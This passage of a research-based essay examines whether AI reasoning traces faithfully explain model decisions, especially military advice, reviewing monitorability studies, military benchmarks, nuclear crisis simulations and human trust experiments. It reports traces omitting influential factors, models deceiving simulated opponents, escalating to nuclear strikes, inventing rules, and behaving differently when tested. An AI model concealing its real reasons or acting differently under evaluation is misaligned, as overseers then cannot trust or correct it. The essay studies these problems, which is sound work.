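A commenter in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's hint study, argues that a model can notice and follow a simple hint within one pass, without needing to write about it. Reasoning that takes many dependent steps, such as planning how to deceive the model's developers, would be much harder to keep out of the text. On this view, the hint tests used cases in which traces were likely to leave out the hint.

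METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that the model had used the clue. Some clues were too complicated to use without written reasoning. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace "almost always" contained enough information for the monitor to detect that use. More complex reasoning was also easier to detect.

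Suppose one prompt says "the answer is C" and another gives a puzzle whose solution is C. A model can copy the letter from the first prompt without mentioning it in the trace. To use the second, it has to solve the puzzle, and if the puzzle is hard enough, some of the solution will appear in the trace.

METR asked whether a trace contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a lower standard than faithfulness. A monitor may correctly detect that a model used a clue even if the trace leaves this out or gives a false reason for the answer. This helps an investigator look for signs of an influence they already suspect, but they still can't assume that the stated reasons are the real ones.

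Emmons and colleagues supported METR's result in 2025. They argued that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks that models could do without a trace, and that monitoring becomes reliable when the trace is necessary. In their experiments with necessary traces, monitors performed perfectly or almost perfectly.

### What a necessary trace can still omit

The argument is weaker when a task needs written reasoning but one of the influences on the answer can act without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The model Qwen3-8B read a patient's details and laboratory results and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing a reasoning trace, so it could not have chosen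 that answer first and justified it afterwards.

They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and generated at least 1,000 traces with and without it for the cases they scored. The difference gives a minimum for how often the detail mattered:

minimum share influenced = (a − b) ÷ a

Here a is the share of diagnoses the model gets right with the detail, and b is the share it gets right without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that detail. If the model's traces disclosed every important influence, the patient's sex would appear as a reason in the traces for at least 20% of its correct answers.

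In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason. Many repeated the patient's details at the start, but another model judged the traces and counted a detail only if the reasoning used it. Similar omissions occurred for age and sex in a second medical test with 48 possible diagnoses.

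Bürger and colleagues tested whether the omitted detail affected the answer only at the end, after the reasoning had settled it. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point in each where its answer stopped changing. At that point they added the patient's sex to the file, left the trace unchanged, and asked for an answer. Adding it then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the figure for the thyroxine field was about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through changes in what the model wrote, even though the text did not present the detail as a reason.

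Similarly, Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't mention, so even when an answer depends on the trace, the trace may omit something that influenced the reasoning.

These results are compatible with METR's. The complicated clues in METR's study needed written reasoning, whereas a patient's sex may only make one line of argument a little more likely than another at many points. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will show up in the trace if the model has to spend enough consecutive passes mainly on it. They have not yet tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a military would probably buy. Like hint tests, their method can't identify which individual answers a detail influenced.

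Even when an answer depends on the trace, the trace can contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school mathematics problems whose working the researchers could verify, and found that correct answers often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models solving university competition mathematics problems sometimes reached the right answer through clearly illogical steps that they did not acknowledge. The researchers could not prove that these steps were deliberate shortcuts rather than lucky mistakes. They advise using traces to find reasons to distrust an answer, not to certify that it is sound.

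### A fuel plan and a judgement of hostile intent

None of these experiments tested military advice, so applying their results to staff work is an inference. The evidence suggests that an investigator should give more weight to a trace of a long calculation than to a trace of a judgement, and should not treat every part of a trace the same way.

Suppose a logistics officer asks a model whether a depot will run short of fuel. The depot starts with 20,000 litres, issues 6,500 a day and must keep 8,000 in reserve. A delivery of 4,000 litres arrives on the first day, and then the road closes for two days. The stock falls to 17,500 litres after the first day, 11,000 after the second and 4,500 after the third. That is below the reserve, so the model should recommend an extra delivery.

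Each figure depends on the one before it. A strong model might calculate three days without writing out the steps, but it would probably need to write the figures down to plan for several depots over two weeks. If the trace counted the first delivery twice, the calculated stock would be 21,500 litres after one day and 8,500 after three, just above the reserve. The model would then probably recommend no extra delivery. An investigator could find the error, correct it and see that the recommendation should have been different. That is good evidence of what went wrong, although the experiments on small models suggest that an error in the trace sometimes doesn't affect the model's answer.

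The assumptions behind the calculation are less certain. If the officer had left the model to estimate daily consumption, a commander's remark about expecting a quiet week might have led it to use 6,500 litres instead of 7,500. The trace might include the figure but not the remark. The rest of the arithmetic would be correct, and the recommendation would depend on it, but the trace would still omit the most important influence on the plan.

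A judgement of hostile intent has less of this visible structure. Suppose a small boat approaches a naval patrol at 30 knots and does not answer the radio. The staff ask a model whether it is hostile. The model can answer in one word, and it may have leaned towards that word before writing anything, as the models in the film example seem to have done. In its trace, it could support "hostile" by citing the speed and the silence, or "not hostile" by citing the boat's size and the nearby fishing grounds and suggesting that the radio was broken.

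An investigator can't check such an argument the way they would check a fuel calculation, because no rule determines how much each fact should count. The deciding influence might have been the boat's registration, or the words "suspected attack craft" in the officer's question. The thyroid experiment is probably the closest parallel, because that model also weighed many details to choose a category. It suggests the problem could remain even if the model needed a long trace to reach its judgement.

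Some parts of an assessment of intent do require calculation. The model might use a series of position reports to work out whether the boat had changed course to follow the patrol. If it does, that calculation deserves more weight than the sentence in which the model infers hostile intent from the change of course.

Which tasks require written reasoning will also change as models improve. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their traces to answer the same questions. Maven has already moved from one developer's models to others'. If one model can work out a fuel plan only by writing out its reasoning, its successor might do so in a single pass. The two traces could look the same in the archive, even though only the first model needed its trace to reach the answer.

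## Reasoning traces in military benchmarks and simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models on military problems mainly to learn how sound, lawful or aggressive their advice is. Some also collected the models' written reasoning and drew conclusions from it. Researchers can measure exactly what a model recommended but may still have to guess why, so their measurements of its advice are more reliable than their interpretations of its reasoning.

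### Reasoning and legal compliance in WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries and places, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember from training. In one scenario, government forces must reopen a supply road through their besieged capital. Rebels hold the upper floors of a six-storey building above the road. If the building collapses, it will fall on a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people. The model plays the government commander and writes a plan.

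Three language models graded the plans using checklists written by experts in military law. Decision quality was scored out of ten on targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops, then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The compliance score was the share of legal tests that the plans passed.

Five of the nine models could run with or without explicit reasoning.

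| Model | Compliance without reasoning | Compliance with reasoning | Gain in decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 0.01 |

On average, reasoning raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points and decision quality by 0.02, which is a fifth of a point on the original ten-point scale. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. All five models improved, which would happen one time in 32 if each were equally likely to improve or worsen. But the models faced the same scenarios and judges, so their results aren't fully independent.

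The judging adds some doubt. All three judges were among the nine models under test, so they helped to grade their own plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists matched the human experts' legal verdict 88.9% of the time on average. This 11% error rate is larger than any of the gains. However, voting among three judges should reduce it, and errors that affect both conditions equally would cancel out.

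Refusals could also have affected the comparison, because the compliance score covers only the scenarios a model answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios in the ordinary mode. If reasoning changed which scenarios it refused, its score could have risen even if its plans were no better.

Li and colleagues then read the traces and concluded that they reveal "the exact mechanism behind this improvement". Models that wrote out their reasoning were more likely to raise legal points before settling on a plan, for example by checking that a target was not a protected site. On this account, writing the legal point down made the model less likely to break the law by oversight.

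That is plausible, since a model's earlier text can affect what it writes next, but reading the traces can't establish it. A model that detects the danger to the hospital may mention the hospital and write a safer plan without the mention causing the plan. The paper also says that legal deliberation reduces violations even when it does not "fundamentally alter" the tactical choice. This makes sense only if the plans changed in smaller ways, such as using a different weapon against the same target.

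It is also unclear what text the researchers read. Their methods section describes using the models' built-in reasoning modes, but their results section describes prompting the models to reason. With the built-in modes, the three closed models would normally have returned only summaries of their reasoning. The published prompt also requires the model to justify its plan under international law, so even the "standard" answers contained written legal reasoning.

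### How to test that explanation

A researcher could take traces that mention the hospital, delete the sentences about it, and have the model write new plans from what remains. As a control, the researcher would delete the same amount of text about something else, such as ammunition. If legal compliance fell only when the hospital sentences were deleted, those sentences probably helped produce the lawful plans. Adding them to traces that lacked them should then raise compliance.

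Li and colleagues suggest telling models to list three legal constraints before recommending anything, a simple safeguard that would allow a similar test. A ministry could compare this with an instruction to list three facts about supplies. If both instructions raised compliance equally, the legal content would not explain the increase.

These tests would show whether legal passages matter on average. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes checking a particular trace by changing the factor identified in it as decisive. Suppose a model rejects tank fire and the reason given in its trace is the hospital. If the model still rejects tank fire when the scenario puts the hospital two kilometres away, the hospital was probably not the deciding reason.

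### Legal language in an unlawful plan

A plan can discuss the law at length and still endanger the people the law protects. Li and colleagues print DeepSeek-V3.2's answer to the hospital scenario. Their reasoning comparison did not include DeepSeek, so the justification comes from the answer itself rather than a separate reasoning trace.

The model's plan bars tanks from firing explosive shells at the building, on grounds of proportionality. It relies instead on a false radio order to make the rebels fight one another. In the plan's stated best case, a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition blows up in the courtyard shared by the building and the hospital. The plan also has snipers shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that such explosions beside the hospital could cause the mass casualties that the plan was ostensibly meant to avoid.

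A reviewer who read only the section on international humanitarian law might approve this plan. The contradiction is visible only when that section is compared with the orders. An investigator can make this comparison without knowing anything about the model's internal computation, and it may be one of the most useful ways to check any written justification.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found that some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify actions. The models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values. An investigator can detect an invented rule by checking the relevant manual, but can't use a manual to determine whether the model gave civilian harm enough weight.

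### Escalation and private reasoning

Research on simulated crises has relied even more on what models write. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three starting situations, with ten simulations of each combination. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Before choosing, the model had to write up to 250 words of private reasoning.

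All five models escalated. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely.

Before one simulated nuclear attack, GPT-3.5 wrote that a rival's new nuclear weapons threatened its nation and that the strike would neutralize them. GPT-4-Base justified another with "We have it! Let's use it." The first explanation sounds much more reasoned than the second, but the study did not test whether either one caused the attack it accompanied.

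Rivera and colleagues were fairly careful in interpreting the models' reasoning. They called it "reported" reasoning, only speculated that the models equated military spending with security, and left systematic analysis of the reasoning to later work. They also recommended pausing a simulation just before an escalation and rerunning it many times to see whether the model escalated consistently.

Later studies have taken up parts of this agenda. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to control escalation, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. Kenneth Payne of King's College London made the fullest attempt to learn from the models' own words, by simulating a set of nuclear crises.

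### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline and could run for 40 turns, while the other four ended after 12 to 20. Each turn had three phases.

1. Reflection: the model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
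2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next move and gave its reasons.
3. Decision: it announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately. The two could differ. It also wrote a private rationale and a statement relating its action to its forecast.

The models chose from 30 options, described only in words. The program gave each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, it randomly raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

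The three models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. Tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one.

Payne concludes from this text that the models deceive, reason about their opponents' beliefs and reflect on their own abilities. Payne also calls their strategic assessments "unprompted". The models did write such assessments, and their public signals often differed from their actions. But in the reflection phase, the models were explicitly asked to judge the opponent's credibility and rate their own reasoning, so they did not raise these subjects on their own, though they could choose what to write about them.

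Some of the content also came from the briefing, which described one leader as unpredictable and fond of bravado. Payne presents Gemini as the model that most often treated unpredictability as a strategy, but a footnote shows that the first quotation illustrating this came from Claude in the same role. Payne answers the general worry about priming by noting that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive behaviour. GPT-5.2 also never presented unpredictability as its strategy, so the briefing can't explain everything. Still, a model may have given a reason because the briefing supplied it, whether or not that reason affected its move.

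### Whether the rationales explain the moves

In an appendix, Payne asks whether the stated reasons inform the decisions or merely justify them. The argument that they inform the decisions begins with the order of the phases. The models wrote the reflection and forecast first, and the program included both in the prompt for the decision, so they could have influenced it, but this order doesn't show that they did. The argument is weaker for the final rationale, which the appendix lists after the action in the same reply. If the models wrote the fields in that order, they chose the action before they began to explain it.

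Payne also cites three observations as evidence. Better forecasting accompanied better results, gaps between signals and actions followed regular patterns, and Claude's stated limits matched its conduct. Claude wrote that threatening strategic nuclear strikes could show resolve without using the weapons, and it never launched an all-out attack. But its training could have produced both the argument and the restraint, in which case their agreement would not show that one caused the other.

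Payne also reports evidence against the connection. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and then chose restraint anyway. Payne attributes this to training on human feedback, but concedes that no outsider can prove it.

One turn shows how easily a reader can attach a rationale to the wrong action. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose the same action, at level 725, describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned them into strategic nuclear war, at level 1,000. Payne explains this in the main text, but also presents the jump from 725 to 1,000 as the climax of a deception and writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000.

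The appendix contains a related mistake. It quotes GPT-5.2 writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and says that the model then escalated to strategic nuclear war, as evidence that reasons and actions matched under deadlines. But the quotation comes from another game, in which GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear strike at level 450. An inquiry could make the same mistake, since a careful researcher with complete data did. A military log should link each rationale to the recommendation it was written for, not to what forces later did.

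Payne's design would make it fairly easy to test whether a model's forecast influences its decision. A researcher could take a stored turn, change the forecast from "the opponent will back down" to "the opponent will strike", keep everything else the same, and run the decision phase 100 times. If the choices didn't change, the forecast probably had little influence. The same method could test the effect of deadlines. Payne acknowledges that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with different scenarios, one of which warned of the regime's destruction.

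### Different advice from the same question

A single trace may also make a recommendation look more settled than it was. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models answered in their own words, 20 times per simulation. The researchers used a program to estimate how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They treated a score of 0.25 as a sign of at least some real difference.

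All five models exceeded that level. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, with a score of 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations, but their military advice was quite different. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for the time being. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and allowing sailors to use flares and sound cannons.

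Much of this variation comes from randomness in how the software picks each token, so the researchers also turned the randomness off and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The answers varied less than before, but still more than rewording alone should cause.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured what the models advised, not why, but their result still shows a limit to what a stored trace can explain. If GPT-4 had written a trace for the first answer, the trace might have given good reasons for withdrawing the destroyer. But it would not have explained why another run with the same information produced a different answer, because part of the explanation would be chance, which a trace cannot record.

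### The missing faithfulness test

No known published study tests whether reasoning traces faithfully explain military advice. WARBENCH measures the quality and legality of plans, the crisis studies measure escalation, and Shrivastava and colleagues measure consistency.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compares models' analyses of ten anonymized battles with those of military officers. The "causal reasoning" it assesses is about events on the battlefield, such as how a supply failure affects an attack. A model could explain these as well as an experienced officer and still not reveal why it chose one plan over another.

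Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. Researchers could add a commander's remark to half the copies of a WARBENCH scenario and compare the plans, much as the thyroid experiment did with details of a patient's file. Because free-text answers vary so much, researchers would have to count specific features, such as whether a plan commits the tanks, over many runs. They could then check whether the remark appears as a reason in the traces often enough to account for the difference.

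### From exam questions to staff work

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence on faithfulness comes mostly from exam questions with fixed answers. It shows that a trace can omit something that changed the answer, which very likely holds for military advice too, since militaries use the same kinds of model. The percentages from exam questions should not be applied to military advice, because they already vary widely between models, cues and judges, and staff work differs from exams in at least three ways that could change them.

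A WARBENCH scenario fits on a page or two, while a real staff planning file may run to hundreds of pages. Each additional fact could influence the answer, and no readable trace can mention them all, so traces should more often omit facts that mattered. But a long problem may also force the model to write down more intermediate results, which makes parts of its reasoning easier to check, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

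Staff work also depends on documents that the software retrieves, and these may conflict. In the study of 15 models, which is the best available evidence here, the models disclosed a user's preferences less often when these arrived through a tool. In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical details with contradictory ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. They say that models tended to pick one report arbitrarily and ignore the other. A trace might then cite the chosen report without mentioning the one the model ignored. The gains from reasoning were found with complete briefs, so they may not hold when reports conflict.

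The third difference is that several models may work on one recommendation. One might summarize intelligence, another propose options and a third draft the order. The third model's trace could faithfully explain why it preferred an option, even if the real cause was that the first model left a warning out of its summary. If each trace had an independent 80% chance of including the decisive factor at its stage, all three would do so in about 51% of cases. An investigator would need every model's inputs and outputs, not just the last trace.

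Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in its title. If the difference extends to military products, even a faithfulness test on realistic staff papers could give a misleading faithfulness rate unless the model could not tell the test from ordinary work.

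## How readers come to treat a trace as a rationale

Even if researchers ever measure how faithful traces are on military questions, an inquiry's conclusions will also depend on how people read the traces. Several features of a trace encourage readers to take it for the real reason behind a decision.

### From a readable text to the commander's reasons

Suppose the convoy in the earlier example has injured someone at the market, and an investigator opens the raw trace. The prose is clear and the figures are right. The investigator now knows that the weak bridge was a good reason to go south. The investigator could easily conclude from this that it was the model's reason, and then that it was the officer's reason too, since the officer accepted the recommendation. The final report might state that the convoy went south because the bridge was too weak, and readers would not notice either inference.

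First-person wording makes it easier to treat a trace as a rationale. "I should check the rating again" reads like a statement from someone who remembers checking, although models write this way because they learned from text that people wrote. Displayed reasoning can also make a system seem more competent. In an experiment with chatbots that people ask for help, *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that users saw a chatbot as trustworthy and competent when its displayed "thinking" stressed expertise. A version that displayed no thinking seemed to make minimal effort.

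Readers also trust a trace more because of its date. A trace that predates the decision has an advantage over a statement given afterwards, because nobody wrote it to escape blame for what happened. But the date proves only that the text existed before the officer acted, not that it produced the recommendation or that the officer read it.

Finally, a trace looks like a staff estimate, the paper in which a staff officer sets out the facts, assumptions and options and recommends a course of action. Commanders are used to reading an estimate as its author's reasons, and they can question the author about it. Some military writers encourage the comparison. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force officer's study of language models in planning, treats the models as "junior lieutenants" and assesses them on character, competence and control, much as commanders assess subordinates. Perry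 concedes that human trust doesn't apply perfectly to machines and that a model's reasoning is untraceable.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) explains that an operator can check a program that identifies tanks by looking at the image, but nobody can check in advance whether a course of action will work. Trust in a plan therefore rests almost entirely on how well it fits human experience, which can reinforce the reader's existing biases. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

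### Whether a trace makes readers more accurate

Experiments since 2025 have tested whether people judge a model's answers better when they can read its reasoning. In the most direct one, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Everyone judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, with a bonus for judging them correctly. The five groups of 25 differed only in what they were shown with each answer.

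| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an after-the-fact case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and after-the-fact cases for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract concludes that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures are more favorable to traces. Readers who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so on balance it helped them. It didn't help them catch mistakes, though, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The groups are small and the tables give no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

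Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The raw trace scored worst, with 56.5% of responses calling it helpful. The after-the-fact case for the answer scored best, at 83.0%, even though DeepSeek V3, a model that had not produced the answer, wrote it. An investigator choosing between a rambling raw trace and a tidy explanation generated later could easily prefer the explanation, which would be the wrong document.

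A larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people found a less favourable effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. The explanations were supporting details in ordinary answers, not reasoning traces, which may account for some of the difference.

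Readers find some errors easily. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, after planting a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the texts. With a plain step-by-step trace, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound traces. When the trace stated a plan and then carried it out, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound traces. Yet more participants chose the planned format as their favourite than any other. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the percentages rest on few judgments. They still suggest that a contractor who restructures traces to look more orderly could make them harder to check.

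### Errors that readers overlook

The planted errors in that experiment were in short problems with definite answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used moral judgments, which are closer to an assessment of proportionality or intent. Each of 800 online participants saw an image, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the conduct in it was acceptable. The researchers had altered most of the traces by removing an important premise, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

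Participants noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the inventions, but only 39.4% of the omissions. Even that last figure overstates how well they detected omissions, because 15.5% of participants also reported an error in traces that had none. The researchers then examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it.

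Participants were also more likely to report an error when the trace's wording was hedged (50.4%) than when it was confident (40.5%), though their trust in the system was about the same in both cases. Those who missed a planted error agreed with the model's verdict nearly as much as those who had read a sound trace. Park and colleagues didn't establish whether agreement causes careless reading or results from it. In either case, an investigator who already thinks a strike was justified should probably ask a sceptical colleague to read the trace.

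Omission is also the failure that hint tests find in traces, and an inquiry would probably be worse at noticing it than these participants were. The participants could see the picture and the description, so they could notice that the reasoning ignored something. An investigator who has the convoy trace but not the planning notes has no way to notice that the commander's remark is missing.

Even careful reading may not reveal how the sentences in a trace depend on each other. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with traces about school mathematics. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 graduates to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the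 later sentence. Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%.

One question concerned a runner's weekly distance, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip as padding. They would more naturally guess that it depended on an earlier sentence restating the 60-metre distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

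Agreement among readers did little to identify the right sentence. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time. Spending longer on a question didn't improve accuracy either. But the test is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Levy and colleagues measured how the sentences depended on each other, not what determined the answer, since a trace can continue with a different sentence and still reach the same total. Even so, if two investigators agree that a passage was decisive, their agreement is weak evidence that it was.

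### Cadets and automation bias

Military readers might be more careful than students and online volunteers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point for automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

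In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, but the gap in switching rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

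The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Members of the public hardly responded to either description.

Distrust can be as dangerous as trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In the experiment, participants in both groups kept their own answers despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though the researchers acknowledge that some may have been confident in their first answer.

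The results are encouraging about military training, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar, so training may not explain all of the difference. The cadets could also check the advice against the picture, which an officer approving a target from a database often can't do. None of them saw any reasoning from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fluent trace would have misled more of them. Reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike suggest that training doesn't always prevent overreliance in wartime.

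### Specialists who rely on traces

Knowing how language models work may not protect readers either. In Barez and colleagues' survey of 1,000 papers, a language model classified each paper by which of its claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect a model's computation. By this test, 21.7% of the papers depended on traces being true accounts. In 18.6% of papers, a method relied on this, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its trace. In the other 3.1%, a safety argument did, such as a claim that humans could oversee a system because its reasoning was visible. A further 15.2% of papers presented traces to people as explanations but didn't base a method or safety argument on them.

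Reliance on traces was more common in fields where mistakes matter most. It appeared in 14 of 35 medical papers, a similar share of papers on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance. The monthly share of papers that relied on traces did not fall between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although evidence against the traces' faithfulness grew throughout that period.

The overall figure is probably too high. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they disagreed with the language model on 10 in which it had found reliance. Most of these used traces in their methods without claiming that the traces explained anything. If the model labeled about 22 of the 100 as showing reliance, the same rate as in the full set, the researchers would have confirmed only about 12. They don't report how many papers with reliance the model missed. Even so, about 12% of the papers, written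 by people who study traces professionally, would rest on an assumption that experiments had already put in doubt.

### Two opposite mistakes in an inquiry

A trace can make an inquiry too lenient. Suppose a commander approves a night strike on a warehouse after looking at the recommendation for 20 seconds. The trace contains a careful paragraph on proportionality, which notes that the workers leave at six and recommends a small munition. An investigator who reads this paragraph may wrongly conclude that someone weighed the risk to civilians, and give the commander credit for it. But the legal question is what the people who decided on the attack did, and this commander never opened the trace and didn't know when the workers left. The paragraph may not even have shaped the recommendation.

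The same kind of text can make an inquiry too harsh. Suppose the trace contains a warning that families may be sheltering in the warehouse, then a remark that time is short, but still ends with a recommendation to strike. If the strike kills a family, the trace reads like the commander's confession. But the commander's screen may have shown only the recommendation, in which case the warning is evidence about the platform's design and about whoever chose what it displays. Or the commander may have read the warning and set it aside because drone footage from that evening showed an empty building. The commander would then have had a sound reason that does not appear in the trace.

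Hindsight makes the harsh mistake more likely. Long traces raise many possibilities, most of which never happen. If a trace lists 20 independent risks, each with a 2% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. About a third of such traces would therefore contain a "warning" that came true, even if the model had no particular insight into any of the risks. An investigator should read the other 19 risks before deciding how clearly the one that came true stood out at the time.

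In both cases, readers mistakenly attribute the model's text to the commander. The remedy is to use display logs, messages and interviews to establish separately what the commander saw, knew and considered.

### People also invent reasons

An officer might object that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet, since inquiries routinely hear human explanations that are also unreliable. Strong psychological evidence supports this objection.

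In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, so position clearly mattered. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their own choices, and instead give reasons that seem plausible for such a choice. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants.

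Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised the stockings experiment in a 2014 review. They pointed out that people who examine the pairs from left to right may really judge the last one to be better, in which case their answers were incomplete but not invented. Zaman and Srivastava similarly defend traces that omit a hint.

In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160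 people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two. About half the participants then argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just expressed.

### A witness and a model under questioning

An officer's account of why the convoy went south may be no more complete than the model's, but an inquiry can do things with a witness that it can't do with a model.

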